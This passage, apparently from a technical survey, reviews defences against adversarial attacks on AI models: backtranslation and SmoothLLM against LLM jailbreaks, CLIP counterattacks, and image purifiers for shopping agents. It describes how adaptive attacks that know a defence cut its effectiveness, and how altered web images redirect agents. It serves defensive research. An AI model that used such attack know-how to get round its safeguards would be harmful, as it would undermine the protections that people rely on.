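### Backtranslation

Wang, Bai and colleagues infer the request from the model's answer instead of the prompt. An attacker chooses every word of the prompt but controls the answer only indirectly, and an answer that satisfies a harmful request usually reveals what the request was. Their defence, backtranslation, has four steps:

1. Let the model write a draft answer. If the draft is a refusal, return a refusal.
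2. Give the draft, without the prompt, to a language model and ask which request it answers. If several are possible, ask for the most harmful one.
3. Calculate how probable the beginning of the draft would be as an answer to the guessed request. If it is too improbable, discard the guess and return the draft.
4. Otherwise, give the guessed request to the original model. If the model refuses it, refuse the user's prompt too. If not, return the draft.

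Like most purifiers, backtranslation relies on a single guess at the original. The instruction to prefer the most harmful request makes the guess cautious, and the third step limits the resulting false refusals. The defence runs during operation and needs no extra training, but it works only if the model has already been trained to refuse plain harmful requests.

The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped in a test with 50 harmful requests. In the last column, the automated attack could query the defended system and revise its prompts.

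| Model | No defence | Attack prepared without the defence | Attack with access to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 88 | 76 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 98 | 94 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 94 | 56 |

Access to the defence helped the attacker most against Vicuna, whose developers had not specifically trained it for safety. Backtranslation still did far better there than the other defences tested, none of which stopped more than 6% of these attacks. But the scoring was lenient, because the defence counted as successful unless GPT-4 rated the answer's harmfulness 10 out of 10. Wang and colleagues also didn't test attacks that use the model's internal probabilities and take the defence into account.

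Backtranslation roughly doubled the time Vicuna took to answer a harmless prompt, from 42 to 87 seconds on the test hardware. Generating only the first 20 tokens in the last step reduced this to 50 seconds, and those tokens are usually enough to recognise a refusal. The average quality of Vicuna's answers fell from 6.80 to 6.34 on a 10-point scale, and to 6.11 without the third step.

In Zhao and colleagues' newer tests, backtranslation stopped 85.5% of attacks on Qwen and 75.1% on Mistral. It refused 37 and 57 of the XSTest prompts, at least twice as many as their own method. They were testing a rival to that method, but the result is plausible because a defence that looks for the most harmful reading of an answer will sometimes find a harmful reading of a harmless one. SmoothLLM, which adapts randomised smoothing to text by changing random characters in the prompt, stopped only 44.2% and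 26.2% of attacks. Unlike noise that leaves a photograph recognisable, these changes can make a mathematics problem unreadable, and Qwen's score on such problems fell from 0.81 to 0.42.

### Fine-tuning and counterattacks on CLIP

CLIP converts an image and a set of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies the image by picking the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's, so it can recognise classes it was not trained to recognise. A defence should preserve this ability, which is difficult with adversarial fine-tuning.

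*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes several attempts to defend CLIP. TeCoA trains CLIP's image encoder to match attacked images with the correct descriptions. PMG-AFT also uses the original model to guide the training. FARE needs no labels and trains the model to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean one.

Test-time counterattacks leave CLIP unchanged and alter the image again. TTC, an earlier method, assumes that an attack has pushed the embedding to a bad place, and looks for a small change that moves it as far away as possible:

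max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x' + δ) − f(x')‖

Here f gives the embedding of an image. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) extends this with a method called MAC, which also counterattacks a slightly shifted, rotated or blurred copy of the image and averages the two results. If small alterations barely change an image's embedding, MAC treats the image as probably clean and weakens the counterattack.

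The table gives their averages over five datasets, as percentages, under a ten-step attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The fine-tuned models were trained with the same budget.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.13 | 0.15 |
| FARE | 57.75 | 6.53 |
| TeCoA | 47.77 | 12.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 50.79 | 15.14 |
| TTC | 64.39 | 23.93 |
| MAC | 66.55 | 36.83 |

MAC has the highest figures in the table on both measures, but Kim and Um prepared the attack on plain CLIP, without the counterattack. On ten other datasets, MAC's robust accuracy was 45.2% against an attack of this kind and only 17.5% against one that took MAC into account. If its robust accuracy in the table fell in the same proportion, it would be about 14%, close to that of the best fine-tuned model. Even the 17.5% is an upper limit, because the attack computed its gradient as if MAC returned the image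 unchanged.

MAC's advantage on clean images is more certain, since it doesn't depend on the attack. MAC is also fairly fast, taking 0.14 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP. Most of its robustness depends on the shifting, rotating and rescaling. Without them, robust accuracy on the ten datasets fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

Fu and Zhang's comparison, which uses a smaller attack budget of 1/255, also favours defences that leave the model unchanged. The best of these, COLA, moves the image's embedding towards those of the class descriptions. Averaged over the nine datasets, it had 46% robust and 62% clean accuracy, while PMG-AFT had 23% and 36%. This comparison doesn't include attacks designed around each defence, so it has the same weakness as the table above.

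### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

An AI agent that shops or searches online sees pictures supplied by strangers, and one altered picture can change what it does. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a mock shop page. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

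A purifier with four denoising steps kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0% against an attacker who didn't know the defence but had prepared the photo to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. Simple treatments that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, such as JPEG compression or added noise, kept the agent's accuracy at 40.0% at most. The next table gives results against the worst of eight prepared attacks, and against an attacker who knows the defence. The loss of clean accuracy was measured on 200 pages, and all other figures come from 60.

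| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, defence unknown (%) | Accuracy, defence known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Four-step purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The purifier loses 30 points when the attacker knows about it, but it still does far better than compression. Adding more noise recovers most of that loss and lowers clean accuracy by about two points, which looks like a good trade-off. However, Lin and colleagues treat the last column as an upper limit for purifiers.

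Earlier purifiers shrink every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text illegible. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this required a vote over 20 purified copies. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so an image would take about 28 seconds if the copies were purified one after another. Purifying the shop page took about one second per copy.

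Lin and colleagues also tested a purifier that infers the attack's strength from each image and sets the noise level to match. Its accuracy under attack was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy. The estimate barely rose for attacked photos because the attack's smooth, blotchy changes looked like normal content. They didn't test an adversarially trained agent, so their results don't show whether adversarial training would protect the agent better.

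### Using both kinds together

Companies that offer language models over the internet usually combine refusal training with moderation around the model. Pratap and colleagues point out that a model running on a user's own computer lacks this moderation. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out a separate classifier, whereas the effects of refusal training are stored in the model's parameters. Refusal training is therefore the only one of these defences that developers of openly available models can be sure to deliver.

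The choice of model can also affect resistance to attack more than the choice of added defence. Pratap and colleagues found this within one type of attack, but models that resisted that type often failed against another. They used only 100 prompts for most comparisons, but their results are a reason to test the model and its defences together.

Most operation-time defences for text also depend on training. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts and recommends it only as one layer among several. Across 33 models, the defence reduced the share of answers in the most harmful range from 49.8% to 26.9%, which is useful but not enough on its own.

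The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier also stops 90%. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same prompts, 10% do and the classifier adds no protection. Using the same model to answer and to check makes shared failures more likely. False refusals also add up. If each layer wrongly refuses a different 2% of harmless prompts, together they refuse 4%, even if the second layer stops no further attacks.
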